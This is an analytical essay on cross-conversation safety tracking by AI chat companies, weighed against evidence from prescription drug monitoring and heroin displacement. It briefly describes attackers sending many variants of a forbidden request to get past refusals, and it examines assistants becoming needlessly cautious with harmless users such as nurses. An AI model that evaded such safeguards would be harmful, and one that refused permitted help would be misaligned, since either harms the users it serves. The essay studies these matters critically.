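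A user could escape notice even with a careful company. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read what users say to its assistant. Christakis, who had proposed a design of this kind, welcomes it as real privacy protection but acknowledges that a provider can't step in to prevent harm in a conversation it can't see.

One reply is that being tracked gives users less reason to go elsewhere than losing a prescription gives patients. A dependent patient whose doctor stops prescribing may be in withdrawal within days and will look for something to stop it. A user who dislikes being tracked feels nothing so urgent, and may never notice a note that only makes the assistant more careful. Driving some people away is also not enough reason to reject a safeguard. Every safeguard does this, including a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, yet few people think that careful companies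 should give up refusing. Opponents need to show that tracking drives away many more people than it helps, or drives away the ones who most need help.

Opponents of tracking also have to be careful about how they use the drug evidence. If conversations are too different from prescriptions for the successes of drug monitoring to support tracking, its failures can't simply be counted as evidence against tracking either. Opponents can still use the switch from prescription drugs to heroin to illustrate how people respond to monitoring. Showing that chat users respond in the same way would require following them after they leave, and the company they left can't see where they went.

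## The case for limited, temporary tracking

A reader could accept much of both arguments. On the middle position, a company can keep information about a danger available to its assistant without building files that others may later demand, as long as it keeps very little. The company should carry forward only facts that bear on a grave danger, delete them soon, and use them only to change the assistant's answers.

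Suppose a man tells an assistant on Sunday that he has been saving up his sleeping pills, then opens a new chat on Wednesday and asks whether they still work after the expiry date. On its own, that question sounds routine. An assistant with a one-line note about Sunday's chat could hold off on answering and ask him how he has been. No employee has to read either chat. If the company deletes the note after a few weeks, nobody can demand it the following year, although they may still be able to demand the chats.

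Supporters of limited, temporary tracking think it avoids the worst of surveillance because its mistakes do little harm. If the system wrongly writes a note about a nurse who asks about lethal doses, she gets a guarded answer about insulin and has to look the dose up elsewhere, but she isn't reported to the police. A company can therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need to report someone. This argument works only if the note affects nothing but the assistant's answers. If the note could also get her banned, the company would need much better evidence before writing it.

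### How OpenAI's safety summaries work

OpenAI announced its version, safety summaries, on May 14, 2026. The process starts when a conversation contains something related to suicide, self-harm or harm to others, but OpenAI has not published the exact trigger. Psychiatrists and psychologists from its Global Physicians Network, which advises the company, helped it decide when to create a summary, how much earlier context matters, and how long the model should consider it.

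A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning then writes the note, which is supposed to be short and factual. The announcement includes no example, but a factual note would presumably record that the man said he was saving pills, not that he is suicidal. OpenAI keeps the note for "a limited time" and uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

If the man's question on Wednesday meets that test, ChatGPT gets the note along with the question. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond by calming the situation, withholding details or suggesting something safer. The company's general approach is to decline the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest with care.

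Users can't switch this tracking off. According to OpenAI's help page *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the assistant may draw on earlier conversations for safety even in a temporary chat, which stays out of the user's history. Turning off memory doesn't prevent this either. An opt-out would probably defeat the purpose, because the people who most wanted to hide a plan would use it. But someone who opens a temporary chat to get a fresh start may not realize that earlier conversations can still affect it.

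The design also weakens part of the argument for tracking, because a note is written only if at least one conversation looks worrying. The woman with the dog and the birthday letters might never trigger one. A prescription database would handle a case like hers better, because it records every monitored prescription, including those that seem unremarkable. OpenAI could catch more people like her by making the trigger more sensitive, but it would then also write notes about many people who have ordinary reasons for rehoming a dog.

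### What the tests found

OpenAI tested the model on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often it gave the intended safe response. OpenAI also had the notes scored for quality and checked whether they made ordinary chats worse.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Safe responses across separate conversations, harm to others | Up 52% |
| Safe responses across separate conversations, suicide and self-harm | Up 39% |
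| Safe responses within one long conversation, suicide and self-harm | Up 50% |
| Safe responses within one long conversation, harm to others | Up 16% |
| Relevance of the notes to safety, over more than 4,000 evaluations | 4.93 out of 5 |
| Factuality of the notes, over the same evaluations | 4.34 out of 5 |
| Ordinary chats with and without the notes | No meaningful user preference |

Only the results for separate conversations are relevant to cross-conversation tracking, and they come from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

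These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the before and after rates. If 52% is a relative increase, safe responses might have risen from 10% of cases to about 15%, which would still be very poor, or from 60% to about 91%, which would be impressive. If it means percentage points, the old rate was at most 48%. Different starting rates may also explain why responses about harm to others improved much more across conversations than within one, while responses about suicide and self-harm improved more within one, since a lower starting rate leaves more room for a large relative gain.

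The factuality score has a similar problem. An average of 4.34 on a scale from 1 to 5 could mean that most notes are slightly imprecise, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest were perfect. A slightly imprecise note would do little harm, but a false one could lead the assistant to treat a harmless person as a danger for as long as the note lasted.

The most important missing number is how often a note makes the assistant needlessly cautious. The test on ordinary chats suggests that someone who wants help with a recipe has little to worry about, but such chats would rarely involve a note, so the test tells us little about the crime novelist or the nurse. A better test would use harmless people with alarming histories and count how often the assistant held back. It should include people like the man who has had suicidal thoughts for fifteen years, who may be given another helpline number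 when he wanted to talk.

OpenAI has not said how long "a limited time" is either. Even a short retention period may not help that man much, because if every bad night produces a new note, he will rarely be without one. He could end up with a nearly permanent record of his worst nights and no record of the fifteen years without an attempt.

None of these tests followed real users to find out whether anyone was safer. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, which could include some of the missing figures. Constantin describes it as a report on violence prevention, so it may not cover suicide, where evidence is needed just as much.

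### Hacking and biology

The argument for connecting conversations is in some ways stronger for biology and cybersecurity, to which OpenAI may extend its methods. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Security professionals ask such questions all the time, but the same questions together could also be steps in an attack.

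This case resembles prescription monitoring more closely than suicide does. An attacker may need an assistant's answers to do the damage, much as an overdose requires the drug, so withholding those answers could prevent the harm directly.

OpenAI already connects conversations in these fields, but it uses account reviews and restrictions rather than short notes that only change an answer. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. An account that reaches a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced capabilities or ban it.

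OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool", because the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. To address this, it lets security researchers and biology organizations apply for trusted access, which allows more sensitive work once OpenAI has vetted them. This gives some harmless people a way to explain themselves before a system wrongly flags them. Offering novelists the same access would be harder, since anyone can claim to be writing a novel.

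### What businesses get

Many businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which an AI company does not store their staff's prompts or the model's answers. These agreements make it hard to find patterns across conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both had to work around this limit.

From June 9, 2026, organizations with agreements limiting data retention had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days if they wanted to use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's stated reasons for the policy concern such attacks, not users in distress. The change did not affect people with personal Claude accounts,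 whose chats the company already kept.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it, so the data kept longer includes whatever looked most suspicious. Anthropic has not explained why 30 days is the right period, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

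In August OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that search for patterns in conversations that the customer stores or holds the encryption keys to. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert and can share more information with OpenAI to appeal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that, at the time of the announcement, outsiders had no way to check that the system could work without employees reading anything. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September.

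Anthropic has since announced something similar. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyze a moving window of recent traffic, in storage the customer can control, and send flags straight to the customer. Anthropic's staff do not need to review the flags. The company says human review still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false positives, but many regulated firms want their own staff to do it.

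These systems show that a company can search for patterns without collecting everything in its own files. They also let the customer see a flag and dispute it, which OpenAI has not offered ordinary ChatGPT users. But the customer here is an employer. If an engineer triggers an alert by asking about malware, her own security team may read it, and she might have preferred that a stranger at Anthropic did. Someone with a personal account has no employer to receive the flag, so the obvious equivalent would be to show it to the user.

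### Notes the user controls

ChatGPT's memory feature already works a little like this. Users can view a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about them, correct it, tell the assistant not to mention something again, or delete it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, another help page, explains these controls but says they are separate from the safety uses of earlier context. It mentions no way to see or correct a safety summary.

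A company could build a safety feature on notes that users choose to keep. The man with recurring suicidal thoughts might write that he has had them for fifteen years, that he has never acted on them, and that on a bad night it helps if someone asks about his dog before giving him a phone number. That note would be more accurate than anything a model could infer from last week's chats. He would have far less reason to feel watched, since he wrote the note and could delete it.

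User-controlled notes can help only people who want the assistant to know about a danger and who wrote the note before the crisis. Someone who wants to hide a danger can leave it out. If prescription monitoring worked the same way, the man with back pain would carry his own list of prescriptions from doctor to doctor, and he would leave four of them off.

A company could combine the two designs by writing safety notes automatically and letting people see and correct them. Some users would then learn what triggers a note and avoid it. Others might be upset to open a settings page and find a summary of the worst thing they said last month. Still, a mistaken note is hard to fix if the person it describes doesn't know it exists. If a company didn't let users delete a note, it could at least let them add their own explanation.

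### Studying trends without tracking anyone

Another way to limit tracking is to study users as a group rather than individually. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio, described in *Clio* (2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, outlines the steps. A model first reads each chat and writes a short description of, for example, what the user asked for, leaving out names and other identifying details. The system then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few chats or users (for example, fewer than 50 chats). Another model checks the summary of each remaining group and grades how well it protects privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

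An analyst using a system like this might discover that thousands of people ask about sleeping pills late at night and that the assistant answers too casually. The company could improve the answer for everyone without identifying any of them. It could also count how often safety notes make the assistant hold back, and publish the figure.

The system would not help the man who mentioned his pills on Sunday and asked about them on Wednesday, because it does not connect his two chats or pass anything to the assistant. Its privacy protections also make rare dangers harder to find, because it discards groups with only a few people. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that identifying details could still slip through several stages at once, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without naming anyone.

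A company can use what it learns from all its users to set rules for everyone, without keeping a record on each person. Constantin reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". A rule like this can't lead the company to misjudge a particular person, because it doesn't require the company to assess individuals. But a historian gets the same limited answer as someone planning an attack. Tracking is attractive partly because it might let the company give the historian a fuller answer.

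### Too weak or too strong

Those who want stronger tracking object that a determined person can easily get around a temporary note by waiting for it to expire, opening another account or using another company's assistant. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a note on the shooter's first account would probably never have carried over to her second. Even a note that works perfectly only changes what the assistant writes and does not alert anyone who could visit the person or take away a gun.

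The system may also miss people who speak openly about their risk. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports on tests of ChatGPT's alerts for parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and the parents' side received no alerts. The tests didn't cover safety summaries, which may have a lower threshold than parent alerts. But if explicit statements can fail to trigger an alert, OpenAI should have to show that subtler ones reliably trigger a safety summary.

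Defenders can reply that most of this objection concerns people determined to cause harm, and that many people in danger are not. The man with the sleeping pills told the assistant about them and did not open a second account to ask his question. A better answer on Wednesday might matter a great deal to him. This reply seems right, but it supports limited notes much more strongly for suicide than for planned violence, because people planning violence have more reason to hide.

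Privacy critics, by contrast, worry that a temporary note is the first step towards a permanent record. Once the system exists, a company can keep its notes longer or attach penalties to them with little new work. OpenAI's recent decisions give this worry some support. In May it presented safety summaries as a way to give better answers, and by October it was planning to pause accounts after several chats that fixate on violence. The company has not said that the pauses use safety summaries, so the notes may be as limited as before.

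The more serious problem may be that, even before it added the notes, OpenAI kept chats that its reviewers could consult before deciding on a ban or a referral. Adding limited notes can improve the assistant's answers, but it does not limit the rest of the system. Limited, temporary tracking would address the privacy critics' objections only if OpenAI published how long it keeps the notes, let people challenge them, and promised not to use them when deciding whether to punish or report someone.

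## Does a shared history change decisions?

Supporters of tracking expect an assistant to respond better when it has a user's history, while opponents expect the history mainly to make it more guarded with harmless people. Which side is right matters most for the limited form of tracking, because its notes affect only the assistant's replies.

Doctors went through a similar change when states gave them access to prescription databases and later required them to use those databases. They prescribed fewer opioids once they had to check. The most direct study of why suggests that what doctors saw in the records explains less than a third of the drop, and most of it seems to have come from the nuisance of checking.

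### What happened when doctors had to look

Buchmueller and Carey used insurance claims from a random 5% of people in Medicare's drug program, about 950,000 in each half-year from 2007 to 2013. The claims show who prescribed each opioid and which pharmacy filled it, so the researchers could count a patient's prescribers without relying on the databases they were evaluating.

Seventeen states set up a database in those years without requiring doctors to consult it, and none of the measures of misuse clearly improved there. In the ten states that introduced such a requirement, the share of opioid users with five or more prescribers in a half-year fell by 8% relative to other states, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by 16%.

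These are large percentage changes in small numbers. Only about 2.3% of opioid users had five or more prescribers, so a fall of 8% means about two fewer doctor shoppers per thousand opioid users. The mandates also had some effect on other patients. The share of people taking any opioid fell by 2.4%, and fewer patients refilled a prescription long before it should have run out. The share on very high daily doses did not change.

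Buchmueller and Carey ran the same analysis on statins and antidepressants to check whether the mandates had merely coincided with a general change in prescribing. They found no effect on either.

New York reported a much larger drop in doctor shopping after its mandate, which multiplied daily searches a hundredfold. The New York State Senate's *Senator Andrew Lanza Announces Progress on State's Efforts to Crack Down* reports that 66,369 professionals searched the registry after the mandate, compared with 5,096 in the first three and a half years of the old registry. It also credits the registry with a 74.9% drop in doctor shopping by the last quarter of 2013. That figure simply compares the quarter with an earlier year, so it includes any fall that would have happened anyway. New York may also have counted doctor shoppers differently. Buchmueller and Carey's 8% is a better guide to what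 a typical mandate achieved.

They found no significant change in opioid poisonings, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a realistic benefit. The margin of error ran from a fall of about 15% to a rise of about 15%. Half of the patients who ever had a poisoning had been doctor shoppers at some point. Even if shopping had caused all of those poisonings, 8% fewer shoppers would have meant only about 4% fewer poisonings.

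A less comforting explanation is that some patients may have sold fewer pills while taking as many as before, and others may have found new sources. Patients in mandate states got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, though this result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. The effect on overdose deaths depends partly on where else people got opioids.

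### Separating information from nuisance

A mandate makes a doctor log in to a separate website and look at the patient's history before she can prescribe. Either the history or the extra step of logging in could lead her to prescribe less.

Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, found a way to separate these effects. They compared Kentucky, whose mandate began in July 2012, with 34 states that had none, using data on 16 million emergency department visits by privately insured adults between 2006 and 2016. Emergency departments suit the question because patients can't choose a doctor who prescribes freely. Doctors there also rarely know the patient and have little time, so both the information and the hassle of looking it up could matter a great deal.

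The researchers divided patients by whether they had filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. If a patient had not, the recent record shows no opioids and gives a doctor no reason to refuse a prescription. Any fall in prescribing to these patients must therefore come from something other than the information in the record. For patients who had filled one, both the information and other factors could reduce prescribing.

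The American Economic Association's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Opioids* (2024), a short summary of the research, describes the first group as patients without problematic histories. The study's test was stricter. A single prescription after a tooth extraction would put someone in the second group, so that group includes many people whose records would not worry anyone.

After the mandate, the share of visits that led to an opioid prescription fell by 2.3 percentage points, from about 26%. It fell by 1.5 points for patients with no recent opioids and by 3.5 points for those with recent opioids. Alpert and colleagues estimated the difference at 1.9 points and attributed it to information. Patients with recent opioids made up 38% of visits, so information lowered prescribing across all visits by about 0.7 points (38% of 1.9), which is 31% of the total fall. The researchers attribute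 the other 69% to nuisance, which they call "hassle costs".

The calculation assumes that, among patients with the same kind of diagnosis, the nuisance of checking records deterred doctors equally whether or not the patient had recently taken opioids. This could be wrong in either direction. A doctor might refuse a patient who asks for oxycodone by name, without checking his record, because she expects it to start an argument. The calculation would wrongly count her refusal as an effect of information. Doctors might also take more trouble over patients who obviously have a long-standing painful illness. Nuisance would then deter them less with recent opioid users, and the calculation would understate the effect of information.

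### Fractures and back pain

To see which patients lost out on painkillers, Alpert and colleagues compared conditions for which a widely used medical guide generally recommends an opioid, such as fractures and kidney stones, with conditions for which it generally doesn't, such as low back pain, headaches and sprains.

| Fall in the share of visits leading to an opioid prescription | No opioids in the past six months | Opioids in the past six months |
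|---|---|---|
| All visits | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Fractures and kidney stones | No measurable change | 3.3 points |
| Low back pain, headaches and sprains | 4.5 points | 8.3 points |

Doctors treating a broken wrist logged in to the monitoring database because the patient needed an opioid. When the patient had an aching back, they were more likely to decide that an opioid wasn't worth the trouble of logging in. The inconvenience made doctors more selective even though they learned nothing about the patient's past from it.

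The information in the record also affected prescribing, especially for the patients it was meant to identify. Among those who had used three or more prescribers or pharmacies in six months, prescribing fell by nearly 9 percentage points, or about a fifth. For fractures and kidney stones, the information explains the whole fall. It is harder to say whether those refusals were right, because someone with a long history of opioids can also break a wrist, and the study did not measure pain. Patients with no recent opioids made about 15% fewer return visits to an emergency department over the next year, which would be surprising if doctors had left many of them in severe pain.

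### How far to trust the 69%

Some of the 69% may come from fear rather than nuisance. A mandate also reminds doctors that the state is watching, and a doctor who fears for her license may prescribe less to everyone. Alpert and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because doctors had known about Kentucky's database for years. But in a survey of Kentucky prescribers, about three-quarters of those who answered believed that the authorities were monitoring them more closely after the mandate. It would be safer to say that 69% of the fall came from something other than the contents of the record.

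In the researchers' second estimate, which weights the results by diagnosis, information and nuisance each account for about half of the fall. This estimate looks less reliable because it averages information's percentage share of the fall across groups of diagnoses. For fractures and kidney stones, the total fall was so close to zero that information's share comes out at several times the total. Those conditions account for 6% of visits but contribute more than half of the final figure. Adding up the falls in percentage points instead puts information's share at about 27%, close to the original result.

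These data cover only privately insured people in one kind of hospital department in one state, so the exact split could easily differ elsewhere. The estimated overall fall also depends on the method, rising from 2.3 to 3.8 points when the comparison group is built differently. The finding that doctors prescribed less to people with nothing on their record is much firmer, and a second study of Kentucky supports it.

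### The doctors who stopped prescribing

*How well do doctors know their patients?* (Buchmueller, Carey and Meille, 2020) compared Kentucky with neighboring Indiana, which had a similar database but no mandate. The study could follow individual doctors because its data covered nearly every opioid prescription filled in the two states in 2012 and 2013, including those paid for in cash.

Some doctors stopped prescribing opioids. Among the quarter who had prescribed least, the chance of writing any opioid prescription in a three-month period fell by 41%. Many of these doctors had only one opioid patient to begin with, and they may have decided that learning a new system for one patient wasn't worthwhile. If so, the inconvenience explains their decision better than the patients' records, which they never opened.

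These doctors had so few patients that their departure made little difference. About 95% of the fall in patients per doctor came from doctors who kept prescribing, but to fewer people. *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?* reports the fall separately for three types of patient. The average doctor prescribed to 34% fewer patients who had used three or more prescribers or pharmacies in a quarter, 17% fewer other repeat patients, and 12% fewer patients who filled just one prescription.

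The largest percentage fall was therefore among doctor shoppers, as the state intended. But there were far fewer of them, so most of the patients who lost a prescription had shown no sign of shopping. Some of these refusals may still have been well informed, because the database also lists sedatives that are dangerous to combine with opioids. But sedatives probably aren't the main explanation, since the results hardly changed when Alpert and colleagues left out patients who had recently taken them.

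### When looking costs nothing

If clinicians prescribe less mainly because checking the database is a nuisance, making the check easier could backfire. *Effect of Integrating Access to a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* (Neprash, Vock and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of an easier check in 43 Minnesota primary care clinics. About half of the clinics got a link to the state database inside the patient's electronic record, so clinicians no longer had to log in to a separate website. An alert also reminded them to look when a patient had several recent opioid prescriptions.

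A typical clinician with the link went from 8.8 searches a month to 14.8, compared with a rise from 6.6 to 6.9 in the other clinics. Minnesota introduced a mandate partway through the trial, but it seemed to increase searches much less than the link did. The trial did not measure prescribing, so it doesn't show whether the extra searches changed the number of opioid prescriptions.

Alpert and colleagues calculate that eliminating the hassle of checking a patient's prescription record would raise opioid prescribing for back pain and similar conditions by at least 2.8 percentage points, or 7%. Most patients have no recent opioids on their record, so a doctor who can check instantly will usually find nothing to discourage a prescription.

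A chat assistant can go further than the Minnesota clinics, because software can attach a safety note to each new conversation automatically. Voluntary databases failed mainly because people had to remember to check them. An automatic note avoids that problem, much like a mandate that every doctor always obeys. But reading a short note takes a model very little computation, so the effort of checking won't make it more cautious. Any change in its decisions has to come from the information in the note.

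Notes would not necessarily have 31% of the effect of a mandate, because that percentage depends on how many people have a history. A patient with recent opioids was involved in 38% of the Kentucky visits, but far fewer chat users would have a safety note. A large average effect across all users would be undesirable, and the effect could be tiny even if the notes worked perfectly.

Kentucky patients who had several prescribers or pharmacies are the more useful comparison. Prescribing to them fell by about a fifth, partly because checking was a nuisance. About 35% of their visits still led to an opioid prescription, more than the average for all patients. The doctors may have had good reasons or may not have checked the patients' records. Neprash and colleagues cite a study of one state where doctors checked for only 52% of the prescriptions that required it. An assistant that always had the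 note might respond more strongly.

There is some evidence that information can have an effect even when doctors are spared the nuisance of looking it up. *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain*, a review, describes a trial in which researchers sent doctors the histories of patients with several prescribers. Those patients then used fewer prescribers than a comparison group did. This is probably the closest counterpart in drug monitoring to a safety note, since the doctors received the histories without having to search for them.

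### What could replace the nuisance

The simplest substitute would be for a company to train its assistant to be vaguer with everyone about drug doses, poisons and weapons. Like the nuisance in Kentucky, this would affect people regardless of their history.

But the nuisance in Kentucky was useful because doctors could get past it with a few minutes' work, and they did so when a patient had a broken bone. If an assistant is vague with a nurse who asks about insulin, she can't do anything to get a full answer. A closer medical equivalent of vague caution would be a rule that every patient gets half the usual painkiller, including those with fractures.

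A better substitute might be for the assistant to ask why someone needs detailed information about lethal doses before giving it. The nurse would mention her ward and the crime novelist her plot, and answering would take each of them a few seconds. Someone with a bad reason could lie, but some people would reconsider, and others might say something that should change how the assistant answers.

In Kentucky, however, the nuisance fell on a doctor trained to judge what the patient needed, while in a chat it would fall on the user, who may be in no state to deal with it. The man who has had suicidal thoughts for fifteen years may leave the chat if he has to explain himself before he can talk. A company would have to limit such questions to requests for dangerous information and not ask them in conversations like his.

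The assistant may not need any friction. In Kentucky, the hassle of checking the monitoring database improved prescribing because many doctors had been giving opioids for conditions that the guide advised against. The extra step made them consider whether the patient really needed the drug. A company can train a model to weigh each request that way, and a model that already did this well would gain nothing from an added obstacle.

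This is a problem for supporters of tracking, because an assistant can ask a clarifying question or judge a request better without remembering earlier conversations. If these bring most of the benefit, a company could get that benefit without keeping records on anyone. Supporters have a good answer in the man who was saving up his sleeping pills. Without a note about Sunday's chat, an assistant could catch his question on Wednesday only by treating everyone who asks about expiry dates as a possible suicide risk. The case for tracking is strongest for people like him, whose later question is worrying only in light of the earlier conversation.

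### An experiment that would separate the two

OpenAI measured its published gains in simulated conversations that were all high-risk. A model that had become more careful with everyone would also have scored better on these, so the gains don't show whether the contents of its notes made the difference.

A fairer test would use pairs of simulated users who ask the same question after different earlier conversations. One could be the man with the sleeping pills, and the other a woman who said on Sunday that she was clearing out her bathroom cabinet before moving house. Both would ask on Wednesday whether sleeping pills still work after the expiry date.

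The researchers would run each case many times under three conditions. In the first, the assistant gets no note. In the second, it gets a warning to be careful with this user, but no facts. In the third, it gets a short, accurate note about Sunday's conversation. The researchers would then count how often the assistant asks how the person is before it answers. The results might look like these invented figures:

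| What the assistant gets | Man saving up pills | Woman clearing out a cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 10% | 10% |
| A warning without facts | 50% | 50% |
| An accurate note | 80% | 5% |

The first two rows should be roughly equal, because the assistant has no information that distinguishes the two users. The warning raises both rates by 40 points, which is the effect of caution alone. The facts then raise the man's rate by another 30 points and lower the woman's by 45. With results like these, supporters could fairly claim that the history improved the assistant's decisions. If the accurate note instead produced 55% for the man and 50% for the woman, the assistant would be reacting to the note's presence and mostly ignoring its contents.

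The test should also include requests where a full answer clearly does good, such as the nurse's question about insulin, to serve as the comparison that fractures provided in Kentucky. If the assistant became vaguer with her too, it would be doing worse than Kentucky's doctors, who continued to treat fractures.

A company could also run a version of the Kentucky study on real accounts. It would turn the notes on for a random half of users, then compare only the people in each half whose earlier chats gave no cause for a note. These people correspond to the patients with no recent opioids. If the assistant was more guarded with them in the half that had notes, their history could not be the reason. Training the model for notes might itself make it more cautious with everyone, so the company would have to use a model with that training in the half that had notes and an otherwise identical model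 without it in the other half.

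## Does the harm move elsewhere?

Suppose a doctor looks up the man with back pain, finds his other prescriptions and refuses to give him more oxycodone. He might enter treatment or go without. He might also buy heroin, which is more dangerous than the pills because he can't know how strong it is or what a dealer has mixed into it. Displacement is the movement of people or harm from a monitored source to an unmonitored one. If enough patients turn to dealers, a database could improve doctors' decisions without saving lives overall. Opponents of chat tracking similarly worry about users leaving a careful assistant, so it matters how strong the evidence for displacement is in the drug case.

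### What happened to overdose deaths

In 2018 Fink and colleagues reviewed 17 studies, ten of which gave weak evidence that the databases reduced fatal opioid overdoses. Three of the studies found more heroin deaths, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. Martins, Ponicki and colleagues (2019) point out in *Prescription drug monitoring programs operational characteristics and fatal heroin poisoning* that only six of the 17 had looked at heroin. Half of the studies that checked for a shift to heroin therefore found signs of it.

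*Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Opioid-Related Outcomes in the United States* (Puac-Polanco, Chihuri and colleagues) found lower death rates in four of eight studies. Results were better where doctors had to check the database.

Looking closely at research that measured both the deaths monitoring may have prevented and the deaths it may have caused helps more than counting studies. A count can't settle the question because it gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones.

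*Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic* (Balestra, Liebert and colleagues, 2021) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare states that opened their electronic databases in different years. Among customers of the largest group of private insurers, the number of people who received an opioid prescription fell by 13.5%. First prescriptions fell the most, by 22.5%, so many people who might have become dependent never started.

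There were also 12% fewer long-term users, meaning patients who got at least 90 days' supply in a year. But the average prescription didn't become clearly weaker or shorter. The researchers conclude that doctors cut some of these patients off instead of tapering their doses. Patients who suddenly lose a drug they depend on have a strong reason to look for it elsewhere.

| After a state opened an electronic database | Deaths, 1999–2017 | Hospital stays for poisoning, 1993–2011 |
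|---|---|---|
| Prescription-type opioids | Down 7.3% | Down 6.7% |
| Heroin (for deaths, also synthetic opioids such as fentanyl) | Up 14% | Up 7.6% |
| All opioids | No clear change | No clear change |

Deaths seem to have moved from one kind of drug to another, with no clear change in the total. The best estimate is a 1.4% rise in total deaths, but the usual margin of error runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 14%. A database that prevented one in twenty deaths could easily produce this result.

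The two opposite changes in deaths are also less certain than they look. Neither would be statistically significant by the most common test. Balestra and colleagues relied instead on a test that randomly reassigns the policy among the states many times and counts how often a change as large as the real one appears. By that test, chance would rarely produce either change.

The hospital figures are more precise because hospital admissions for poisoning are more common than deaths. For all opioids combined, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 3% to a rise of about 1%, so a large net benefit is unlikely. Total hospital costs for opioid poisonings rose by 3%, mostly because of the extra heroin cases. However, these figures end in 2011, before fentanyl came to dominate the illegal supply.

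### One in six

Balestra and colleagues also estimated how many patients switched to heroin. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022), reports that one in six people who lost access to prescription opioids started using heroin, but this figure is less certain than it sounds.

The estimate of roughly one new heroin user for every six patients who lost prescriptions comes from combining two data sources, not from following individual patients. The researchers used insurance claims to measure prescriptions and a national survey that asks people whether they have ever used heroin. After a database opened, the number who had used heroin rose by 8.5%, a result that is significant only at the looser 10% level. The researchers converted the changes in prescriptions and heroin use into numbers of people,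 then divided the new heroin users by the patients who had lost prescriptions, which gave 0.18.

The insurance claims covered only privately insured people, while the survey covered everyone. The researchers therefore had to assume how far prescriptions fell among people without private insurance. The figure of 0.18 assumes prescriptions fell equally in both groups. If everyone without private insurance had stopped getting opioids, the figure would be 0.06, or about one in seventeen. If their prescriptions had not fallen at all, it would be 0.26, or about one in four.

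Some of the new heroin users may never have had a prescription, but may have taken pills from a friend whose doctor then stopped prescribing. Balestra and colleagues acknowledge that such people make their estimate too high. They still think patients who lost prescriptions are the group most likely to have switched, and cite research in which nearly 80% of heroin users had taken prescription opioids first. That finding fits their account, but it doesn't show that most people who take prescription opioids go on to use heroin, and they estimate that five out of six do not.

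The other five may not have been well. The number of people who had used painkillers without a prescription rose by 3%, and the street price of oxycodone rose by about 15%, as would happen if more people were competing for fewer pills. The number who received treatment for drug use did not rise, so the databases don't seem to have led many people to get help.

### Where people switched and where they didn't

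*Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic* (Kc, Kim and Liu, 2022) found a larger effect on heroin when states required doctors to check prescription records. Opioid prescriptions fell by 6.1%, while heroin deaths rose by 6.37 per million people per year, an increase of 50.1%. According to *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking* (Dave, Erten and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of mandates by Kim (2021) also found that heroin deaths rose while prescription opioid deaths fell.

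Kc and colleagues found no significant switch to heroin in states where fewer people had depended on painkillers beforehand, where heroin was harder to get, or where treatment was easier to get, though there could still have been a small switch. Similarly, Balestra and colleagues saw heroin use and heroin deaths rise less in states where more doctors could prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, but the researchers had too little data to be confident.

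Earlier dependence also matters within states. Mallatt (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Prescriptions*, used police records from 735 counties to count incidents involving heroin. The databases had no significant effect on the overall rate, but this average hid a rise of 49% to 89% in the tenth of counties that had received the most oxycodone per person. Police may have been looking harder for heroin in those counties, but the pattern is what one would expect if heavy users were the ones who switched.

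The type of program may also affect heroin deaths. Martins and colleagues found that these deaths were 22% higher by the third year after a state opened an electronic database. But between 2010 and 2016, states whose programs were more likely to search for suspicious patterns and report them unprompted had 6% fewer heroin deaths than states with weak programs. The researchers suggest that these reports may help identify patients who need treatment.

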